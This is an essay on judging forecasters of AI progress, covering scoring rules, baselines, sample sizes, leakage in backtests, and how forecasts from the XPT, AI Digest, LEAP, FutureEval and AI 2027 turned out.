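Some forecasts about AI get an answer within a year or two, and a group that has made enough of them can find out how good it is. The quickest method is to count successes. The State of AI Report has 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 graded forecasts, but its authors attached no probabilities to them. Suppose that the events in the 33 hits happened and the other 36 events didn't. The authors could have held any of these beliefs beforehand:

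| Probabilities they might have had in mind | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 80% for the events that happened, 20% for the others | 0.04 |
| 50% for every event | 0.25 |
| 90% for every event | 0.43 |

A reader would also need to know how often such events happen anyway. If one in ten comparable events happens, a list of 69 forecasts should contain about seven hits, and 33 would be superb. If half of them happen, 33 is slightly worse than chance. The State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of its forecasts are of unlikely events. That is fair, but the report doesn't estimate how unlikely they are. The success rate also depends on how partial hits are counted. For the ten forecasts made in 2025, it is 20% if only full hits count and 45% if partial hits earn half credit.

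### Fixing the list before the answers arrive

A group that wants a usable track record should publish its complete list of questions before the first one resolves. The same file should list the members, the formula for combining their forecasts, the dates on which forecasts count, the scoring rule, and how missing answers are treated. The group should then score every question on the list or explain why it cancelled the question.

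Without such a list, a group can look good by publishing only its successes. Suppose it forecasts either 20% or 80% at random for events that each have a 50% chance of happening. Half of its forecasts will score 0.04 and half 0.64, for an average of 0.34, which is worse than always saying 50%. If it publishes only the half that turned out well, its published average is 0.04.

Even an honest group can create a misleading record by scoring questions as they resolve, because questions with a deadline can resolve yes early but rarely no. Take 100 questions about whether something will happen by the end of 2030, each with a 30% chance, and suppose that 15 of the events have happened by 2028:

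| | Brier score on the 15 resolved by 2028 | Brier score on all 100 after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who says 30% every time | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Forecaster who says 90% every time | 0.01 | 0.57 |

In 2028 the reckless forecaster looks almost perfect. Scorers can fix this by leaving each question out of the score until its planned deadline has passed, even if it resolved years earlier. The track record then takes longer to build, which is a drawback for questions about AI.

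Unanswered questions also distort a track record, because members who skip the hard ones get misleadingly good average scores. The organiser can either compare members only on the questions they have in common, as Zarnowitz did with his economists, or replace each missing forecast with the group's aggregate forecast from that date, so that skipping a question gives no advantage over the group.

Changes in membership are harder to correct for. Suppose a group averages 0.10 for two years, all its members leave, and their replacements average 0.20 over the next two. The four-year record of 0.15 describes neither team, and it would lead readers in the fifth year to expect better forecasts than they will get. The group should publish the dates when members joined and left, and score each period separately. If some members stayed throughout, it can also publish a separate aggregate of their forecasts.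 A group that changes the equations in its model should likewise keep a separate record for the new version.

### Something to beat

A Brier score means little without another forecast on the same questions to compare it with, so the group should also record simple baseline forecasts in the file. One baseline assumes no change, and another assumes that the recent trend continues.

Say the best AI score on a benchmark was 40% at the end of 2025 and 60% a year later. The group forecasts 75% for the end of 2027, and the actual score turns out to be 78%.

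| Forecast | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 18 points |
| Trend, same gain in points | 80% | 2 points |
| Trend, same growth in odds | 77% | 1 point |
| The group | 75% | 3 points |

The group did far better than the no-change forecast but worse than both versions of the trend. The two versions diverge quickly. By the end of 2028, a gain of 20 points a year reaches 100%, while multiplying the odds by 2.25 each year gives 88%. A group that picks its trend line after the results are in can usually find one that it beats.

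For a yes-or-no question, past errors can turn the trend into a probability. If scores on similar benchmarks beat their trend by at least five points in 3 of the last 20 cases, the baseline probability of that happening again is 15%. The group's improvement over the baseline is also worth stating as a percentage. A group that scores 0.15 has 40% less error than a baseline that scores 0.25, but only about 6% less than one that scores 0.16.

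The group should score its members and its aggregate separately against these baselines. It shouldn't boast that its mean forecast beat the average member, because the mean can't do worse. Beating the member who scored best on earlier questions would be an achievement.

If a prediction market covers the same question, copying its price is a much harder baseline to beat. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. *The copier line* compared 527 forecasters on that benchmark with the market price they had been shown. It found that 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. Both findings can be true, since superforecasters may not beat the market either. A few apparent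 winners would have meant little, because if all 527 forecasters were exactly as good as the market, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still declare about 26 of them better.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that nobody had established whether the top systems were forecasting independently or just processing market prices. It noted that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a financial interest in the answer.

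The mix of questions also affects which forecaster scores better. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a list with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips, and scores about 0.125. Another knows only that the rare events have a 5% chance, but lowers its score on the coin-flip questions from 0.25 to 0.15. It scores better overall, at about 0.10. A group that cares mostly about rare disasters would want the first forecaster, so it should report scores for the two kinds of question separately.

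### How many questions it takes

Suppose a group's true advantage over its baseline is 0.02 in Brier score. That advantage is useful, but luck on individual questions can easily hide it. To estimate it, the organiser subtracts the group's score from the baseline's on each question and averages the differences. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. Both figures are illustrative, and once a group has its own results, it should use their spread instead.

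The average over *n* independent questions has a standard error, or typical error from luck, of 0.2/√*n*. By the usual convention, the organiser calls an edge real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen only 5% of the time if there were no edge. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, known as 80% power, the true edge must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. So the group needs

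*n* = (2.8 × 0.2 / 0.02)² = 784 questions

| Independent questions | Chance of detecting the edge | Chance that the worse forecaster is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7% | 33% |
| 100 | 17% | 16% |
| 400 | 52% | 2% |
| 784 | 80% | 0.3% |

With twenty questions, the worse forecaster comes out ahead a third of the time. A larger edge of 0.05 would take only about 125 questions to detect. Most groups that forecast AI will have fewer than that, so they should publish the average difference with its 95% interval (about two standard errors either side) and accept that the interval will often include zero. An interval that includes zero means the test didn't detect a difference between the two forecasters, not that they are equally good.

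### When every question has the same cause

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about AI rarely are. In a year of unusually fast progress, a group of optimists could win on nearly every question just by being right about the overall pace of progress.

If every pair of questions has the same correlation *r*, then *n* questions carry as much information about the average as

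*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 sounds harmless, but it has a drastic effect. These figures are again illustrative:

| Questions asked | Worth, if the correlation is 0.01 | Worth, if the correlation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9 |
| 784 | 89 | 9.9 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 10 |

With a correlation of 0.1 between questions, no list gives more information than ten independent questions would. The standard error can't fall below 0.063, about three times the edge the group is trying to detect. A list could give as much information as 784 independent questions only if the correlation were below 0.0013.

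The correlation in this formula is between the differences in score, not between the events. If a fast year was equally unlikely under the group's forecasts and the baseline's, most of its effect on the scores cancels out when the organiser subtracts one from the other. The correlation is most dangerous when the group and the baseline disagree about the pace of progress, which is often what people want to test. The organiser can't measure the correlation from one year's questions, because luck that affects all of them looks exactly like skill.

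Paleka and colleagues describe an AI system that has to forecast, in September 2024, American politics and economics for 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A careful system would allow for both results, but a system that assumed one winner would score very well if it guessed right. The top scorer among many systems is therefore likely to be an overconfident one that got lucky.

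Their remedy is to test forecasters over several separate periods, varying both when the forecasts are made and when the questions resolve. A group can do this by asking 25 questions every quarter instead of 100 every January. Its members then see how fast AI has moved before they forecast the next batch, so one surprise shouldn't distort the whole year's scores. The quarters won't be fully independent, but they still test the group better than a single yearly batch.

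### Ten professionals against 274 bots

FutureEval, a recurring tournament run by Metaculus, follows much of this procedure. It compares AI forecasting systems ("bots") with ten of Metaculus' best human forecasters ("Pros"). Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers an early 2026 round in which 173 bots answered up to 297 scored questions on topics from Tesla's deliveries to elections. The Pros answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them.

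It picked the team's ten bots by their results on the questions that the Pros did not answer. If it had used the 99 shared questions instead, the team would have included bots that were merely lucky on them. For a round in early 2025, Wilson and Bash noted that they had chosen the selection method before knowing the results. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

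The head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −12 means the bots gave the outcome about 11% less probability than the Pros did, for instance 71% instead of 80%.

| Round | Score of the ten-bot team | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
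| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer score comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and has a p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. That is not the probability that they are equal. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the interval in the last row. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring one but less precise, so it is compatible with a clear lead for either side. Metaculus warned in the spring against mistaking such a result for a tie.

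The comparison with 2025 is much stronger, because the intervals don't overlap. But Metaculus selects a new bot team and asks new questions each season, so the table shows that the best available bots have caught up without showing whether any particular bot has improved.

Although the teams were nearly level in both rounds, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. When Wilson combined all 274 summer bots, they scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten. Adding many bots had also lowered the score in the spring, when the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and teams of thirty or more did clearly worse. Metaculus attributed this to the weaker bots. Of the 173 spring bots, 62 were Metaculus's own and ran different models with the same prompt, so a vote among all the bots counted many similar forecasts.

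The spring results also show why simple counts mislead. The Pros did better on 64% of the shared questions, but the average score difference was close to zero because the bots tended to win by larger margins. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, answered only 71 of the 99 questions. It would have ranked fifth among the Pros and bots by average score, but it came fifteenth by total score, which Metaculus uses. Both ranks are valid, and they differ because a total treats an unanswered question as average performance, while an average ignores it.

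FutureEval's questions resolve within months and cover all kinds of news, so the results are weak evidence of who would better forecast next year's progress in AI, let alone the arrival of AGI.

### Tests on questions that already have answers

Waiting for answers is slow, so many developers of AI forecasters test them on past questions. They give the system only the information available on some earlier date and ask it to forecast what came next. Paleka and colleagues found several ways the answers can leak to the system.

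The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a developer used the question to test a system in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if she had died. A system can therefore infer that the answer is no from the test date and the fact that all the questions have resolved. This is the deadline problem again, because the developer kept only questions that resolved early. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another gave away their answers this way.

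Questions written afterwards from news reports have a similar flaw, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers could get over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right, apparently by using clues like this.

Date-limited searches also leak later information. A search limited to the months before October 2024 returned a page about Nihon Hidankyo winning the Nobel Peace Prize that October, because the page was wrongly dated January. Correctly dated pages can also give hints. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a December 2018 cutoff, the results featured the city's virology institute, probably because today's ranking of old pages reflects what people became interested in later.

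The model's training data may also run past the date its developer gives. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data. When the researchers told the model that its data ran to November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on 15 November. They couldn't rule out a good guess, since a visit was already under discussion in October.

Developers can reduce these leaks by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date, by limiting searches to a fixed archive of dated pages, and by starting from the model's release date instead of its stated cutoff. Members of a human group can't forget last year's news, so past questions are useful for practice but not for a track record. The safest test for both people and AI uses questions that nobody can answer yet.

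### What an ignorant forecaster can get away with

Even a perfect list of future questions would not solve a more basic problem, which is that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being much use. Brier's rain forecasts showed that someone can do this by stating the average chance of rain every day. *Calibeating* (2022) points out that the Brier score reveals this weakness, but a calibration test does not.

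Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be almost certain of becoming well calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. The forecaster has to choose some forecasts at random. Otherwise, an opponent who controlled the weather could send sunshine whenever the forecast chance of rain was 50% or more, and rain whenever it was lower.

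Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, explain the proof as a game between a forecaster and an opponent who chooses the weather to make the forecaster look badly calibrated. If the opponent had to announce a plan, including the odds used for any random choices, the forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain, round it to the nearest 10%, say, and be close to calibrated. The minimax theorem, a classic result about such games, shows that the forecaster can do equally well without hearing the plan by choosing the right random strategy. The same strategy works whatever the weather, so the forecaster doesn't need to know any meteorology.

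Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended this to every test that gives a verdict after a finite number of days and passes a true expert with high probability however the world works. An ignorant forecaster can pass any such test with the same high probability. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a lottery over known ones.

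A pass mark for the Brier score shows why. If the events are really coin flips, even a true expert will say 50% every time and score 0.25. A tester who can't rule this out has to pass anyone with a score of 0.25, including someone who says 50% because they know nothing.

These theorems rely on strong assumptions: the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, and the tester starts with no idea of how the world works. Sandroni proved that a winning strategy exists, but it may be hard to calculate. The theorems also are not evidence that real forecasters are cheating.

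Dropping an assumption can make testing possible again. Stewart showed that a test can generally work if the tester has some prior beliefs about the world and accepts what those beliefs imply is a small risk of failing a true expert. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, found that there are tests a forecaster who knows nothing can't pass, but these require the forecaster to state in advance what they would predict given data nobody has seen yet. For example, they would have to say what they would predict after a year of fast progress and after a slow one, as in the conditional forecasts in the previous section.

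The most practical solution is to compare rival experts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative testing of experts*, proved that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. The test compares how much probability each expert gave to what happened, and doesn't require knowing what they would have predicted in other circumstances. Suppose one expert says 80% on each of twenty questions, the other says 50%, and sixteen of the events occur. Each event that occurs favours the first expert by 80 to 50, and each event that fails to occur favours the second by 50 to 20. Multiplying these ratios across all twenty questions gives a ratio of about 47 to 1 in favour of the first expert.

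Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, test experts on the occasions when they disagree. Suppose that in certain months one expert gives a 40% chance of rising unemployment and another gives 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so at least one of them will fail if the disagreement continues long enough. Feinberg and Stewart proved that a true expert always passes this test, whatever the others do, and that a false expert tested beside a true one fails in all but a "small" set of possible worlds. "Small" is meant in the topological sense, not as "unlikely", and the guarantee is for an endless series of forecasts. False experts do fail within a finite time, but how long it takes depends on the world and on their strategies.

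Both results need at least one expert who knows the true probabilities, and nobody knows them for AI. If neither expert knows them, a comparison can at best identify the less ignorant one. It also provides little evidence when their forecasts are close. If one expert says 55% and the other 50% on twenty questions, and eleven of the events occur, the evidence favours the first by only 1.1 to 1. The superforecasters and experts in the XPT had this problem, since they gave similar forecasts for near-term benchmarks and very different ones for extinction. To settle such a dispute, two groups should search for questions that will resolve soon and on which their probabilities are far apart, and give those priority.

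## How group forecasts of AI progress have turned out

The XPT included a few questions of this kind. In 2022 its superforecasters and experts gave similar central forecasts for AI's benchmark scores, but the experts thought very high scores were more likely. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI results:

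| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying the ratios of these probabilities, as in the previous section's test for rival experts, gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. That would be strong evidence if the four results were independent, but they probably had much the same cause, the rapid improvement of large language models. If the four together count as only one result, the odds are about 3 to 1.

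The experts' optimism about technology was less helpful on questions outside AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median expert had forecast 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. Over all 38 questions, which also covered nuclear and biological weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

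The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the field ahead of five in six of the others. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, and none that it beat a simple continuation of the trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. These baselines did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the four AI results, though, a forecast of no change would have been even further off than the superforecasters were.

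The institute had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on extinction to trust, but it had almost no correlation with any view on long-run risk. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because most of the 38 questions had little to do with AI. A better test comes in 2030, when the tournament's next questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

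### Forecasters who expected fast progress

AI Digest recruited respondents for its 2025 survey mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and Epoch AI describes most of them as fairly junior. Of the 421 respondents, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

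| | Latest figure given to forecasters | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
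| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, even allowing for the flawed measurements described earlier. The median was nearly exact on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. It was too low on Cybench, where some respondents had ignored the existing trend and others had thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. It was too high on SWE-bench, where many had expected companies to train for the test because it featured prominently in their announcements. Epoch AI thinks that argument was sound and isn't sure why scores didn't rise further.

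The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast of 40% owed a lot to people who answered after OpenAI announced, while the survey was open, that o3 had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered earlier. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 275 answered after the announcement. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project answered before it and came 41st overall, but 8th among the 138 early forecasters.

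The revenue forecast was the furthest off, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. Applying that growth to the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which would have closed roughly 40% of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew nearly 4.8 times in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple. Some respondents might have confused annualised revenue with the year's total, but of the 33 who explained their reasoning, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the total.

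Respondents did worse on OpenAI's risk ratings. Their median forecasts were a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organisers resolved all three questions yes, so these forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Most of the error came from the weapons question, whose resolution is open to dispute.

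People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, even though Epoch AI found that the first group usually gave higher benchmark forecasts. A person can also expect human-level AI later because they think benchmark scores are a poor measure of how close AI is to replacing workers, and a year of high scores isn't evidence against that view.

### Experts who expected slower progress

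LEAP is the best source of expert forecasts for 2026. In its white paper, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the great majority of the panel's forecasts predicted far less progress than AI company leaders did when they warned of imminent superintelligence. The panel's end-of-year forecasts can't be scored until then, but AI has already passed several of them.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

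The experts forecast a score of 14%, or about two of the test's 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Their forecast was clearly too low, but the size of the miss is hard to judge on such a small test. A reader pointed out that the previous four best models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to that total.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes four times out of five. The longest horizon of any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

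The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared many of these forecasts with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says the panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the total had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

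Todd's own forecasts were mixed. On FrontierMath, Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In October, Todd's METR forecast of 6 hours still seemed on track, but a forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue looked possibly too high. Todd blames the low forecasts partly on uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Many of them fell between the old trend and the new one, and AI progress continued at the faster rate.

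The panel's superforecasters may also have misjudged AI progress in their own field. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028. Five months later the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had probably matched them, and that one system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. The forecast could still be right, since it was about when AI would beat superforecasters rather than match them.

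The forecasters behind these medians disagreed a lot. About half the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts comes from differences between people, and half from each person's own uncertainty. The median expert forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro in 2030 was 33%, but a quarter of the superforecasters gave at least 60%.

### The mathematics nobody expected

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the organisers of the long-running survey of AI researchers asked more than 1,000 people who had published at top conferences when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. The median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

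Other groups expected it sooner, but still not this soon:

| Who forecast | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem | Median of about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, August to September 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or substantially helps to | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| 17 Metaculus forecasters | AI solves one independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035 |

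The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which surveyed 277 experts. The condition about a journal comes from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) and may keep the question open for years after the proof. LEAP's standard is the easiest of the three to meet, so its experts should have been the most optimistic.

LEAP's experts may have been unlucky, since they gave this a 10% chance by 2027. Judging the researchers fairly would require knowing how much probability they gave to 2026, which the median doesn't show. Their median of 2054 was also calculated from respondents' answers rather than given by them directly. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each person gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the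 curves, and both steps involve choices that can move the result. Still, it seems very unlikely that another reasonable choice would have moved 2054 anywhere near 2026.

The survey was also slow to reach the public. In July 2025 its lead researcher, Katja Grace, wrote in a comment on *AI researcher surveys with similar results to Katja Grace* that the results "should be out soon". The file Todd links to appears to date from September 2026, the month OpenAI published its solution. If so, the forecast came out too late to help the public prepare.

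Forecasts over a few months did better. In Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, 118 people forecast how many problems on a list of unsolved ones would be marked as solved by AI on 1 May 2026. The crowd gave about 63% to "1 or fewer", which was correct. The rest of its probability was on higher numbers, so if anything it expected slightly too much. The result was a poor guide to what AI would achieve in mathematics over the next four months.

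Todd gave a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, partly because solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, might be much easier than having new ideas. That was a reasonable concern about what a benchmark measures, but it led to a forecast that was much too low.

### Grading a story by its speed

*AI 2027* gives dates for events but no probabilities for most of them, so it needs a different kind of grading. Its authors measure how fast the world is moving compared with the story. A score of 100% means the world is keeping pace with the story, and 50% means it is moving half as fast.

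Suppose a scenario has a company's revenue growing from $10 billion to $40 billion in a year, but its real revenue reaches only $20 billion. A grader could defensibly score this as 33%, because revenue rose by $10 billion instead of $30 billion, or as 50%, because it doubled once instead of twice.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. The project sorted 15 numerical predictions into categories, scored each category and averaged the scores, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given higher figures, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project had good reason to prefer the categories, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered less informative than what AI can do.

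The ratio of 0.65 can be converted back into dates. The story came out in April 2025, about 21 months before its rapid "takeoff" to superintelligence begins at the start of 2027, and 33 months before the takeoff ends. Dividing both by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

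In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to 70–90%. The update also dropped some old predictions, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up. The dropped predictions included the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, one of which was among the forecasters' worst misses. They had expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to rise from 72% to 85%, but it reached only 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what they predicted. Dropping expired predictions makes sense when estimating the current pace, but a track record should keep them.

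The authors listed other misses. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its lead was closer to zero to two months. By mid-2026, China had not merged its AI projects as the story described, and security at the leading American companies was weaker than in the story. The authors called their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, though they wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure of it. Revenue, however, was higher than they expected. OpenAI's was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion they forecast, and the difference then grew. For September 2026, the story gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion, but Anthropic's was around $65 billion, according to Todd.

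A single ratio hides much of this variation. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that the 80% score for company finances averaged revenue, which was ahead of the story's forecast, and valuation, which was behind it.

The score for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software work at AI companies, was even more misleading. It was only 17%, mostly because the forecasters had revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose they first thought that AI made the work 1.3 times as fast and expected this to reach 1.5. They later decide that it started at 1.1 and has now reached 1.3. Uplift has risen by as much as they expected, but compared with their original starting point, it seems not to have risen at all. Kokotajlo conceded in a discussion with AI Futures Project readers that the revision arguably made the score too harsh.

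A grader and a forecaster can also disagree about what the forecast predicted. AI 2027 included a graph of METR's 80% time horizon that contained an error. Progress in 2025 ran at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' model that matched the story's dates.

The authors judged that most descriptions in the story matched 2025 well, but descriptions are harder to grade, and they were grading their own work. They considered AI's ability to help make biological weapons on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk levels. A reader objected that the companies had acted out of caution. Anthropic, for example, had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger protections.

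The more serious problem is that the ratio mostly measures predictions that were easy to make. Almost any forecaster who extended the trends of early 2025 would have been roughly right about 2026. *AI 2027* stands out for predicting that AI will then greatly accelerate AI research, and progress at 80% of the predicted pace before that point is weak evidence about what will happen after it.

The first evidence on this came in November 2026. Using METR's estimates for Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. The result surprised them. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by then was under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

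The estimate is uncertain, and the figures come from one company. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. Tadepalli argued that more computing power for experiments probably explains much of the acceleration. If the figures are right, a group best known for expecting rapid progress underestimated it on the measure most important to its story.

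### Was everyone too slow?

Todd's title makes a strong claim, and the records only partly support it.

| What people forecast | Who forecast it | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| AI at the mathematics olympiad and on three older benchmarks | XPT | Too low |
| Cybench and OSWorld in 2025 | AI Digest respondents | Too low |
| Company revenue | AI Digest respondents, LEAP superforecasters, *AI 2027* | Too low, though *AI 2027* only slightly for 2025 |
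| Major open problems in mathematics | AI researchers, LEAP experts | Too low |
| RE-Bench and FrontierMath in 2025 | AI Digest respondents | About right |
| Effects on jobs and economic growth by 2026 | Most forecasters, according to Todd | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified in 2025 | AI Digest respondents, *AI 2027* | Too high |
| Public concern about AI | AI Digest respondents, *AI 2027* | Too high |
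| OpenAI's valuation in 2025 | *AI 2027* | Too high |

Forecasts of AI capabilities and revenue were usually too low. The clearest overestimates were about how the public and investors would react, but some benchmark forecasts were also too high. In Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a small group of traders gave a 59% chance that the score would reach 50%, but the actual result was nearly ten points below that threshold.

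The timing of Todd's comparison also favours its conclusion. By October, a forecast of the best score by the end of 2026 could already have proved too low, but it couldn't yet have proved too high. Forecasts that were too low are therefore counted first, like questions that resolve yes before their deadline. This hardly matters for LEAP's misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, which are very large, but a fair count of the panel's misses in each direction won't be possible until January.

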